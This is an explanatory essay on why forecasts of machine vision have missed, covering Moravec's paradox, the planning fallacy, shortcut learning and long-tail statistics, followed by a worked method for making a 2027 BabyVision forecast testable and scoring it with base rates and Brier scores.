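Most forecasts of machine vision came without a calculation that critics could check for a faulty number, so explanations of their errors have to start from how people judge difficulty, plan their work and talk about it in public. AI researchers have proposed several such explanations, mostly for forecasts that were too early. They are much less useful for explaining forecasts that were too late.

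### Why seeing looks easy

People see without noticing any effort, so it is hard for them to judge how much work seeing takes. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals' senses have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are bad at it.

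Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes experts who overlooked this. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother, which excludes much of vision. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either now or in the near future. Ng's claim has held up better than Simon's. When Kang and colleagues showed people pictures for 80 milliseconds, 13 of the 20 models tested outperformed the people.

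Differences between people may also mislead forecasters. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that we judge how hard a task is by how far the best people are ahead of everyone else. Nearly everyone sees well and few people can do research mathematics, so mathematics looks harder. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate mathematical reasoning and programming before plumbing or surgery. So far that order looks right. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. The same month, the best of eight models in HumanSightBench solved only 27.5% of counting questions that adults had answered within a minute.

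*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. The essay adds that vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012, a change the paradox had not predicted.

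The objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict dates. The paradox is more plausible as an explanation of why people misjudge vision, but it fits the forecasts of the 1960s better than later ones. By 1970 Minsky and Papert knew from experience how hard it was to find the edges of a cube, and the engineers who promised driverless cars in 2015 had decades of such experience to draw on. Knowing how much work seeing involves can even make a forecaster too cautious. In a 2012 essay, Karpathy listed the hidden steps in understanding one photograph of Barack Obama and concluded that machines were very far from managing it.

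### Early successes in easy conditions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of treating every improvement, however small, as progress along a continuous path to human intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

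Karpathy described a mistake of this kind to Patel. Around 2014, a friend who worked on what is now Waymo took him for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. "I thought it was very close," he said. But one perfect ride is weak evidence, because a car that makes a serious mistake on one ride in ten will still complete nine in ten without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an engineer would need about 3,000 rides in a row without a serious mistake, on the mix of streets and weather that customers will meet.

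Some first steps do lead to working systems, though. Rosenblatt's perceptron could barely tell left from right in 1958, but today's vision systems are its distant descendants. Dreyfus's doubts also went too far in at least one case. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. By the late 1980s, an engineer at Bell Laboratories had built a robot that followed the ball with cameras and hit it back.

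The fallacy is therefore hard to spot in advance, but researchers can partly test for it by removing one of the restrictions and measuring how much performance falls. ObjectNet did this with odd camera angles, and accuracy fell steeply, which showed that the models' success had depended heavily on conventional photographs. A small drop would have been much better evidence that the same method could keep improving. The equivalent test for Karpathy's ride would have been a ride in the same car through an unfamiliar city on a wet night.

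### Underestimating one's own work

People also misjudge how long their own work will take, even when they have done similar work before, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked Canadian psychology students when they would finish various tasks, then compared the answers with when they actually finished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
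|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School work due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School assignment, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The averages in the first four rows leave out students who had not finished when the researchers last checked, so the real delays were longer. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their school work on time, but only about half that share did. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, the thesis writers said 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half of them met even that estimate.

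Recordings of students thinking aloud suggest why. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would carry out the plan, 3% were about problems that might come up, and only 1% were about past problems.

Reminding students of their past did not help on its own. The bias disappeared only when they also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and described how that could happen. On average, these students predicted they would take 7.0 days and took 7.0, because some were now too pessimistic and offset those who were too optimistic. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such instructions.

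The planning fallacy probably contributed to the Summer Vision Project's optimistic schedule, since the planners were scheduling their own group's work, but the effect is too small to explain the biggest misses. The thesis writers took 1.6 times as long as they expected. With the same overrun, Tesla would have met Elon Musk's two-year promise of December 2015 in early 2019. Musk's forecast was more uncertain because nobody knew what a car that could drive anywhere would need, whereas the students knew roughly what writing a thesis involved.

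The bias also reversed when people judged someone else's work. In the last experiment, the people doing the tutorial predicted on average that they would finish in 5.5 days, and they took 6.8. Other students predicted that they would take 8.5. This could help explain why company founders tend to be too early about their own products while the researchers in the Grace surveys were often too late about the field. The explanation is tentative, because the experts of 1973 were also judging other people's work and were decades too early about recognising faces.

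### Good scores from shortcuts

A benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traced many failures of deep learning to shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer on the training pictures but are not the ones the designers intended. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, a network can score well by recognising grass. Test pictures from the same source will not reveal this, but a picture of a cow on a beach might.

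*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes in its review of later work that networks may rely on a picture's background or texture instead of the object. In *Be Persistent* (2024), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie see traces of shortcut learning in several problems that researchers usually study separately, including sensitivity to adversarial images and bias towards majority groups.

The names of programs and benchmarks make the misunderstanding worse. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed they had programmed understanding. He recommended a label like "G0034" until they could convince someone else that they had. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, which are often named after a general ability such as reading comprehension. When a system beats the human score, headlines report that machines have acquired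 that ability. Similarly, in 2015 one man's 5.1% error rate on ImageNet was called "human recognition performance".

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that animals and people take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, but the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. Students do something similar when they memorise past exam papers. A shortcut therefore shows that a test can be passed in an easier way than intended, but it doesn't prove that the system can't see.

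Newer models avoid many of the old shortcuts. CLIP, for example, lost far less accuracy on ObjectNet than an older network with the same ImageNet score. In 2025, models described new photographs that had never been online about as well as familiar ones. Other shortcuts remain. Four models, for example, read "cirto" in a comic's speech bubble as "Grito". A forecaster who relies on a benchmark should therefore check whether models still do well on pictures from other sources, and whether they do badly without the pictures, as GPT-6 Astra did on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

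### The long tail in numbers

Even a system without shortcuts has to handle the long tail of rare situations. Many things roughly follow a Zipf distribution. If we rank street situations from most to least common, the frequency of the *r*th is roughly proportional to 1/*rᵃ*. When *a* is 2, the tenth situation is a hundredth as common as the first.

Suppose a system can handle only situations that it met in training, and the list of possible situations is endless.

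1. After *n* training scenes, the system has probably met every situation whose frequency is well above 1/*n*, and has missed most of those that are much rarer.
2. The borderline situation has a rank proportional to *n*^(1/*a*).
3. Adding up the frequencies of everything rarer gives the chance that the next scene is of a new kind. This chance is proportional to 1/*n*^(1 − 1/*a*).

With *a* = 2, the chance is about 0.69/√*n*, or 0.7% after 10,000 scenes, 0.07% after a million and 0.007% after 100 million. Cutting the chance to a tenth takes 100 times as much data, and a flatter distribution requires far more.

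| *a* | New situations after a million scenes | Data needed to halve that share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | 11% | 64 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much |

The right value of *a* for a real street is unknown, so the table shows only how the problem grows.

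Karpathy's rule that every extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is more optimistic than this. If *a* is 2 and a team collects data at a constant rate, each nine takes about 100 times as long as the one before. A team can add nines at a steady pace only if its data or methods improve exponentially. For example, if its total data doubled every year, the data would grow a hundredfold every 6.6 years, which is enough for one more nine. Karpathy told Patel that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, though he wasn't sure how many. METR's later trend for Tesla implies about five and a half years per nine.

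Even at a steady pace, a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will be much too early. If a team takes two years to reach 90%, it has gained 45 points a year. At that rate it would gain the remaining 9.99 points to 99.99% in less than three months, but by Karpathy's rule it needs six more years.

Patel objected to the whole calculation because a system can handle situations it has never encountered. In his view, much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which now come with general models. If someone in the road waves a car down, such a model may understand the gesture without having trained on it. Using AI in a new field would then be more like expanding a driverless taxi service to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this really comes with the models, because they still made many mistakes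 and had gaps.

The tail of rare situations may also be finite. Suppose there are one million possible situations and *a* is 1. The share of scenes that show a new situation is 31% after 100,000 scenes, 15% after a million, 3% after ten million and less than 0.001% after 100 million. Progress looks slow for a long time and then finishes quickly, so a forecast extrapolated from the early stages would be too late.

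### Who gains from an early date

Early dates can attract money and attention. Buehler and colleagues note that backers of big construction projects may deliberately give optimistic dates to win approval. In AI as a whole, Mitchell writes, an apparent breakthrough brings bold predictions and investment, then progress stalls and the funding disappears. In 1984 McDermott warned that if autonomous vehicles failed to appear within five years, people might be unable to get money for anything connected with AI. Funding did collapse about five years later.

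One promise in Mitchell's collection came from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. In 2015 he said a company goal for the next five to ten years was "to basically get better than human level" at all the main senses, including vision. The ten years ended in 2025, and in late 2026 adults still beat the best models at counting objects and judging whether someone could reach something. Zuckerberg called it a goal and named no test, so missing it did him little harm.

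The published record can lean towards early dates even if nobody exaggerates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and anyone collecting predictions will record their dates. The others will probably leave it out. One real collection included Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, but at first left out Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. Optimists are also more likely to join a field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this could make combined forecasts too early by something like decades.

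Incentives can work the other way too. A researcher who wants a grant has a reason to say that the problem remains unsolved, as Minsky and Papert did in their 1970 proposal. People are also optimistic when they have nothing to gain. Buehler's team told some students that the study was meant to check their accuracy, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. Incentives probably explain which forecasts reach the newspapers better than they explain what forecasters believe.

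### Testing for a bias towards early dates

All these explanations assume that forecasts really do lean early. The best-known attempt to test this used predictions of human-level AI in general, because there are far more of those than of vision forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year and reported three main findings:

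- About a third of the experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.
- Non-experts gave much the same answers (13 of 33 in that range), and so did the 15 people whose dates had already passed.
- Few people seemed to place AI just in time to save their own lives, a habit known as the Maes-Garreau law. Of 55 predictions, 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

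It is convenient for forecasters to keep predicting a date about 20 years away, because that is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass anyone soon.

The comparison with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the data. The new groups did differ. People working specifically on human-level AI were the most optimistic, with 54% putting it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism.

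The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. By any given year, short predictions have had more chances to fail than long ones, so a collection of failed predictions will make forecasters look rash even if they were not. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted that AI would arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it had not arrived by the end of 2010. All three ten-year groups would have failed, along with two of the 20-year groups and one of the 30-year groups. Ten-year predictions would then make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions.

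After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, 65 predictions remained. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six public statements from before 1980 expected AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This supports the popular image of rash pioneers, but the 1972 survey that Firschein and colleagues reprinted covered about ten times as many people, and its median was 50 years, later than in most modern surveys. Since then, public statements have tended to give earlier dates than surveys of similar people, by a rough estimate of less than a decade.

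There is thus fair evidence that people who publicly announce a date are more optimistic than their colleagues, but much less evidence that researchers in general predict too early. A preference for dates 20 years ahead is a sign of guesswork, but a guess can be right. One made in 2010 would point to 2030, which no longer looks rash after the progress of 2026. For vision, surveys and tournaments suggest that forecasters have been cautious about test scores, while promises about products were usually too early.

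### When the method changes

Forecasts are often too late because forecasters assume that future systems will work like present ones. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or longer. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. But AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest the year before, using features it had learned from photographs. Karpathy made the same kind of mistake in 2011 when he based his guess at a ceiling for CIFAR-10 on the best method of the day.

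Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs mainly work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate grind well, at least for projects they are not running themselves. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and the 2026 proof came from a kind of tool that did not exist when they wrote. Someone who mistakes a problem of insight for one of grind can set the date too early while the idea is missing and too late once somebody has it.

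Erdil recommends extrapolating only for tasks that machines can already do to some extent. For the rest, he would start from the human brain, much as Moravec did. He thinks researchers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but still lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution took at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and he estimates that people have used up to 10³⁰ on AI so far. If the necessary amount is equally likely to fall anywhere in those 15 powers of ten, and people increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case his reasoning is wrong. But he thinks the true figure is higher, because people, unlike evolution, could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power to train and run the model.

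This reasoning allows for a change of method, but the answer depends mainly on an assumption. If 10⁴⁰ operations were certain to be enough, the same reasoning would give 30% before any adjustment. We also can't tell from a general probability of finding better algorithms which visual task will benefit first. Expecting a breakthrough can also make a forecast too early. Rosenblatt was right that machines would learn to recognise people from examples, but he could not have known how many decades of faster computers and larger datasets that would take.

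Smaller improvements can overturn a forecast much sooner. In January 2026, leading models failed most of the tangled-line puzzles in the Baby Vision test, but by November GPT-6 Astra was solving most puzzles of a similar kind. A forecast that treated the January scores as a lasting limit would have been wrong within a year.

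## How to evaluate a short-horizon forecast of a perception milestone

Many forecasts of machine vision were too vague to judge or gave no probability, but readers can fix both problems themselves. The procedure below is for short-horizon forecasts, those due within about three years, for which current test scores are still a useful guide.

1. Rewrite the claim so that a stranger could tell whether it came true.
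2. Estimate its probability from past cases, the current trend and the steps that must happen before the deadline.
3. Write down what to expect along the way if the forecast is on course, and how much each result would change the probability.
4. Score the forecast when the deadline passes.

The first example applies these steps to a sample forecast for the end of 2027. The second applies similar steps to an online argument from 2015, whose deadlines have passed, so it can be checked against what happened.

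### Making the claim testable

The claim that AI will soon match people at basic visual tasks can be tested with *BabyVision* (2026), Chen and colleagues' collection of puzzles for children, because it has a published adult score. HumanSightBench would be harder to use because three adults solved every question in it, so a model could only match them by getting everything right.

| What to specify | Sample forecast |
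|---|---|
| Task | All 388 BabyVision puzzles, as released in January 2026 |
| Image conditions | The original image files. The model may crop, enlarge and measure them with Python code, but may not search the web |
| Human baseline | 94.1%, the average adult score |
| Reliability threshold | At least 365 puzzles right, on average over three runs |
| Cost and speed | At most $1 and five minutes per puzzle |
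| Availability | Anyone can use the model, free or for a fee |
| Deadline | A public score by 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | The developer's score or an independent tester's; if they disagree, the tester's |

The rule about Python matters most. In January the best model scored 49.7%. In July *Kimi K3*, a model card from the Chinese developer Moonshot, listed scores for five models that could use Python. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 90.5%, according to the version of the table in ProPakistani, a news site. With code, a model can enlarge one corner of a picture or compare the exact colours of two pixels, which nobody can do by eye. A forecaster can reasonably allow or forbid this, but has to choose before the result is known.

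The limits on cost and speed also prevent disputes over scores that ordinary users would never get. Without these limits, a developer could run a model hundreds of times on each puzzle and use the most common answer to claim such a score.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

The sample forecast is about an average score. Forecasts about products often need a stricter threshold, such as "right 99.9% of the time", and checking whether a system meets it takes a surprising number of trials.

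If a system makes a mistake on each trial with probability *e*, and the trials are independent, its chance of making no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e*, a tester needs enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%. This takes roughly 3/*e* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

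| Reliability | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | About 470 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A system that is exactly 99.9% reliable would pass the error-free version of this test only 5% of the time, while one that is 99.99% reliable would pass 74% of the time. A company therefore needs a system much more reliable than its target to have a good chance of proving that it meets the target.

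By the same rule, a perfect score on BabyVision would support a claim of at most 99.2% reliability, and only on puzzles like the ones it contains. HumanSightBench has 25 line-tracing questions, so a perfect score on those would support a claim of at most 89%.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated items are not. Kelly and colleagues gave each model 544 questions six times, for a total of 3,264 attempts. The questions come in families of four, so each family accounts for 24 attempts that test the same skill. A model that misreads one picture of stacked boxes will probably misread it again, and may well misread the next one too. The attempts are therefore a weaker test for 99.9% than 3,264 independent trials would be.

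A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With *m* = 24, the 3,264 attempts are worth:

- 3,264 independent trials if *ρ* is 0
- 989 if *ρ* is 0.1
- 261 if *ρ* is 0.5
- 136, the number of families, if *ρ* is 1

Even 3,264 right answers in a row would support a reliability of only about 98.9% if the correlation *ρ* were 0.5. The tester also can't estimate *ρ* from an error-free run, and has to use results from models that made mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra lost points almost entirely by failing the same questions repeatedly, which suggests a high correlation. For a camera that inspects IV bags, a thousand bags from different batches and shifts would be far better evidence than ten bags photographed a hundred times each.

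### The base rate

A base rate for the sample forecast should come from how long machines took to match the human score on earlier benchmarks, five of which have usable dates.

| Benchmark | Released | Matched a named human score | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| ImageNet challenge | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 2024 | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | Not by July 2026 | 0.5 so far |
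| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | Not yet | 0.1 so far |

The count should include the two unfinished tests, because leaving them out would limit it to benchmarks that machines had already beaten. Together the five tests lasted 13.3 years and produced three matches, a rate of about 0.23 a year. If the chance is constant over time, the probability of a match in any one year is 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 20%. Over the nearly 13 months from early December 2026 to the deadline, it is about 21%.

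This estimate of the yearly chance is uncertain. It falls to about 15% if models matched humans on ImageNet in 2020, as they did by the stricter human baseline, and rises to about 35% if only tests released since 2024 are counted. It also relies on a small convenience sample of five famous benchmarks.

More seriously, the calculation treats a test on which models score 20% the same as one on which they nearly match people. In July the best BabyVision score was only 3.6 points below the adult average. Two of the earlier benchmarks are closer comparisons. In September 2014 the best ImageNet error was 1.6 points worse than Karpathy's, and a model beat him five months later. The best CIFAR-10 score was then about two points below his, and a model passed him in 2015. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to these two successes in two cases, which gives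 3/4, or 75%. That is a better starting point than 21%, though it rests on only two cases.

Confident public predictions also have a low base rate of success. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded 12 predictions about what AI would do by or during 2025. One was right and one was partly right. Nine overestimated how fast AI would progress, and one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. The list may be representative of the predictions readers come across, though, as Taylor points out, not of opinion in general.

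### The trend and its ceiling

Between January and July 2026, the best model's error on BabyVision fell from 50.3% to 9.5%, which is 2.4 halvings in about six months. Matching the adults requires an error of 5.9%, another 0.7 of a halving, which would take less than two months at the same pace. At a tenth of that pace, the model would still match the adults at about the deadline.

That pace isn't a reliable guide to future progress, because the July models had Python and the January models apparently didn't. Some of the gain came from adding Python, which a developer can do only once. A model released since July may already have passed 94.1%, so forecasters should check for such a score first.

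Wrong answers in the key could stop the trend just short of its target, as they did with ImageNet's top-1 error. Adults marked by the same key lost 5.9% of the points, so the share of wrong answers is unlikely to be much higher than that. A model that sees perfectly should therefore do about as well as the adults or better, but a very good model might fall short. To match them, it would have to solve 96% of the puzzles with correct answers in the key if 2% of the answers are wrong, and 99% if 5% are wrong.

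Memorised answers could instead raise scores. Chen and colleagues released their puzzles publicly, so later models may have trained on them. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. The sample forecast doesn't exclude models that may have trained on the puzzles, because outsiders can rarely check what a company trained on. Including these models makes the forecast easier to judge but less informative about how well models see.

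A model that scores high on BabyVision might still do poorly on other visual tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9% on BabyVision with Python, but it solved only 37.2% of the questions on *HumanSightBench*, even with three attempts at each. Part of the gap arises because the two benchmarks test different skills and *HumanSightBench* removed easy questions. Still, if AI is reported to have matched adults on BabyVision in 2027, that won't show that it can do other visual tasks, such as counting the eggs in a tray.

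Given the 75% base rate, the fast trend and the possible ceiling, a 90% chance that some developer will have a good enough model by the deadline seems reasonable. This is a judgment, and another careful reader could defend 80% or 95%.

### From a capable model to a public score

For the forecast to come true, somebody must build a good enough model, make it available and publish a score that meets the conditions, all by the end of 2027. The forecast's probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

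The last step is easy to overlook. Developers choose which tests to report, and they have little reason to keep reporting one once every leading model does well on it. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website in October 2026, the main chart showed 14 tests of coding, science and knowledge work. "Available" also needs a definition. Customers could use K3.1 Pro that day, but Moonshot had yet to release the model's weights, which let people run it on their own computers, and promised them by 4 November.

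The table gives the resulting probability for the sample forecast and for two variants. Every figure in the three middle columns is an assumption.

| Version of the forecast | Built | Released, if built | Score published, if released | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, Python allowed | 90% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| BabyVision, no Python | 70% | 98% | 60% | 41% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 35% | 98% | 95% | 33% |

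Banning Python roughly halves the probability, partly because the puzzles are harder without it. Moonshot's table also included only scores with Python, so a qualifying score might never be published.

On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best model scores 55.4% and people score 93.1%. To match people by the deadline, the error rate would have to halve 2.7 times, or about once every five months. That is slower than the recent pace on BabyVision but much faster than the pace on ImageNet in its best years. A published score is more likely here because Scale Labs runs a public leaderboard for the test.

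All three versions are fair readings of "AI will match people on a 2026 vision test by the end of 2027", so a forecaster who left the test unnamed could mean anything from 33% to 79%. The main estimate also depends on four assumptions that the table doesn't show:

- The July scores came from the same 388 puzzles and the same answer key as the January scores. If Moonshot used a subset or a more lenient marker, the gap is wider than 3.6 points.
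- The key has few enough mistakes for a very good model to reach 94.1%.
- A leading model can do the puzzles for under $1 and within five minutes each. If not, the pass may come from a system that breaks the rules.
- No law or agreement delays new models by many months.

### Signs to expect along the way

Evaluation of a forecast due in 13 months should start before the deadline. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a good example of how to do this. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Late that year Greenblatt set out how to judge the prediction. He would count it as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of three things: carry out AI research with practically no human help, do nearly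 all the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory, or do most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge as soon as", so Greenblatt took it to mean a probability of about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

Greenblatt then worked backwards from a hypothetical arrival in March 2027 to what people should see first. By March 2026, models would complete most tasks that take an engineer at an AI company a day. They would complete most two-week tasks by June, most tasks that take many months by September, and practically all research engineering by December. Greenblatt himself expected models in December 2026 to be roughly where that schedule put them in March 2026.

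These signs are useful because the two sides disagree about them. "Models will improve in 2026" would not have been useful, since both sides expected it. Greenblatt also said in advance that he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if the June description came true. If 2026 went as he expected, he said, Anthropic should say that it had been wrong and give more weight to slower trends. He admitted that some signs would be hard to check, because only the companies know how much AI speeds up their own engineers.

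Greenblatt based his dates on AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He compressed its timeline to about 60% of its length. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing actual with predicted progress on each quantity, such as a benchmark score or the computing power used in training. A result of 1 meant progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was half as fast as predicted. The overall result was about 0.65.

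The 0.65 figure depended on how the project averaged its 15 predictions. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging all 15 directly gave 0.75, and their median was 0.84. At a constant 0.65, the scenario's rapid final phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

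The same method applies to a vision forecast. Suppose a forecaster expected a score to rise by ten points in six months and it rose by 6.5. Progress was 0.65 times as fast as forecast, so at that pace the 12 months that remained on the original schedule become about 18 (12 ÷ 0.65). Using several measures is better than using one, because a single model release can make any one score jump.

A public BabyVision score of at least 92%, with Python, by 31 March 2027 would be a good sign for the sample forecast. The assumed chance of such a score is 85% if the forecast is going to come true and 30% if it isn't. The current odds that the forecast will come true are 79 to 21, or 3.8 to 1.

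- If the score appears, multiply the odds by 85/30. They rise to about 10.7 to 1, a probability of 91%.
- If it doesn't, multiply them by 15/70. They fall to about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 45%.

A missing score would lower the probability much more than a good one would raise it, because the forecast already assumes things will go well. Writing the numbers down in December makes it harder to dismiss a missing score in April.

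### Scoring the forecast

Two scoring rules are common, and a lower score is better in both. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Probability stated | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
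|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

When the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores more than twice as badly as a 60% forecast under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. The rules differ more at the extremes. Raising the failed forecast from 90% to 99% increases its Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its logarithmic score from 2.30 to 4.61. A failed forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however accurate later forecasts are.

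The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 60% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). If they say 90% to sound decisive, their expected Brier score worsens to 0.33, and their expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.67 to 0.98.

In a forecast from Taylor's collection, Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability ("p=.6") that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline. That doesn't change the score, because the forecast specified both the year and the family of models. But how close the forecast came is useful for judging how fast AI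 was improving, so it is worth recording how late an event was as well as whether it met the deadline.

One result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since even calibrated forecasts of 60% fail four times in ten. Greenblatt similarly argues that if Anthropic meant its prediction as a 50% chance, its failure alone should not change anyone's mind very much.

A single failed forecast made at 90% confidence is stronger evidence of overconfidence, but still limited. Suppose the forecaster is either well calibrated or overconfident, and that if overconfident, their "90%" events happen only 60% of the time. A failure is then four times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident (40% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of overconfidence by four. A reader who began with odds of one to four would end at even odds.

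A calibrated forecaster who made 20 independent forecasts at 90% would have five or more failures only about 4% of the time, so five failures would be a real warning. But a forecaster whose 90% forecasts came true only 75% of the time would have five or more failures in only about 58% of such sets, so this test would often miss overconfidence. Twenty forecasts about vision models due on the same date would provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones, because a single new model could settle most of them.

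A single result can still help compare forecasts of the same event. If the sample forecast comes true, the 79% estimate will get a Brier score of 0.04 and the simple base rate of 21% will get 0.62. If it fails, the scores will be reversed. Over many forecasts, that comparison would show whether the extra work on trends and ceilings improved accuracy.

### An argument from 2015

In early 2015, just after Microsoft announced an ImageNet error of 4.94%, several people argued on an online forum about the future of machine vision. A sceptic predicted that the next ten years would bring no robot butlers or maids, and no big commercial success based on dramatic improvements in vision science. The sceptic expected companies to succeed only by avoiding the hard part of the problem, as factories do when they control lighting, clutter and camera position. An optimist replied that computers would "mop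 up humans on all vision tasks" in the next few years, and that machine vision was "quite nearly a solved problem".

Neither forecaster gave a probability, and both claims were more extreme than they sound. The optimist needed machines to win at every visual task. If there were only ten tasks, and machines had an independent 80% chance of winning at each, their chance of winning at all ten would be 11%. The sceptic needed every company in every industry to fail for ten years. If the chance of a big success were only 10% each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 35%. A reader in 2015 could have made these calculations and doubted both forecasts.

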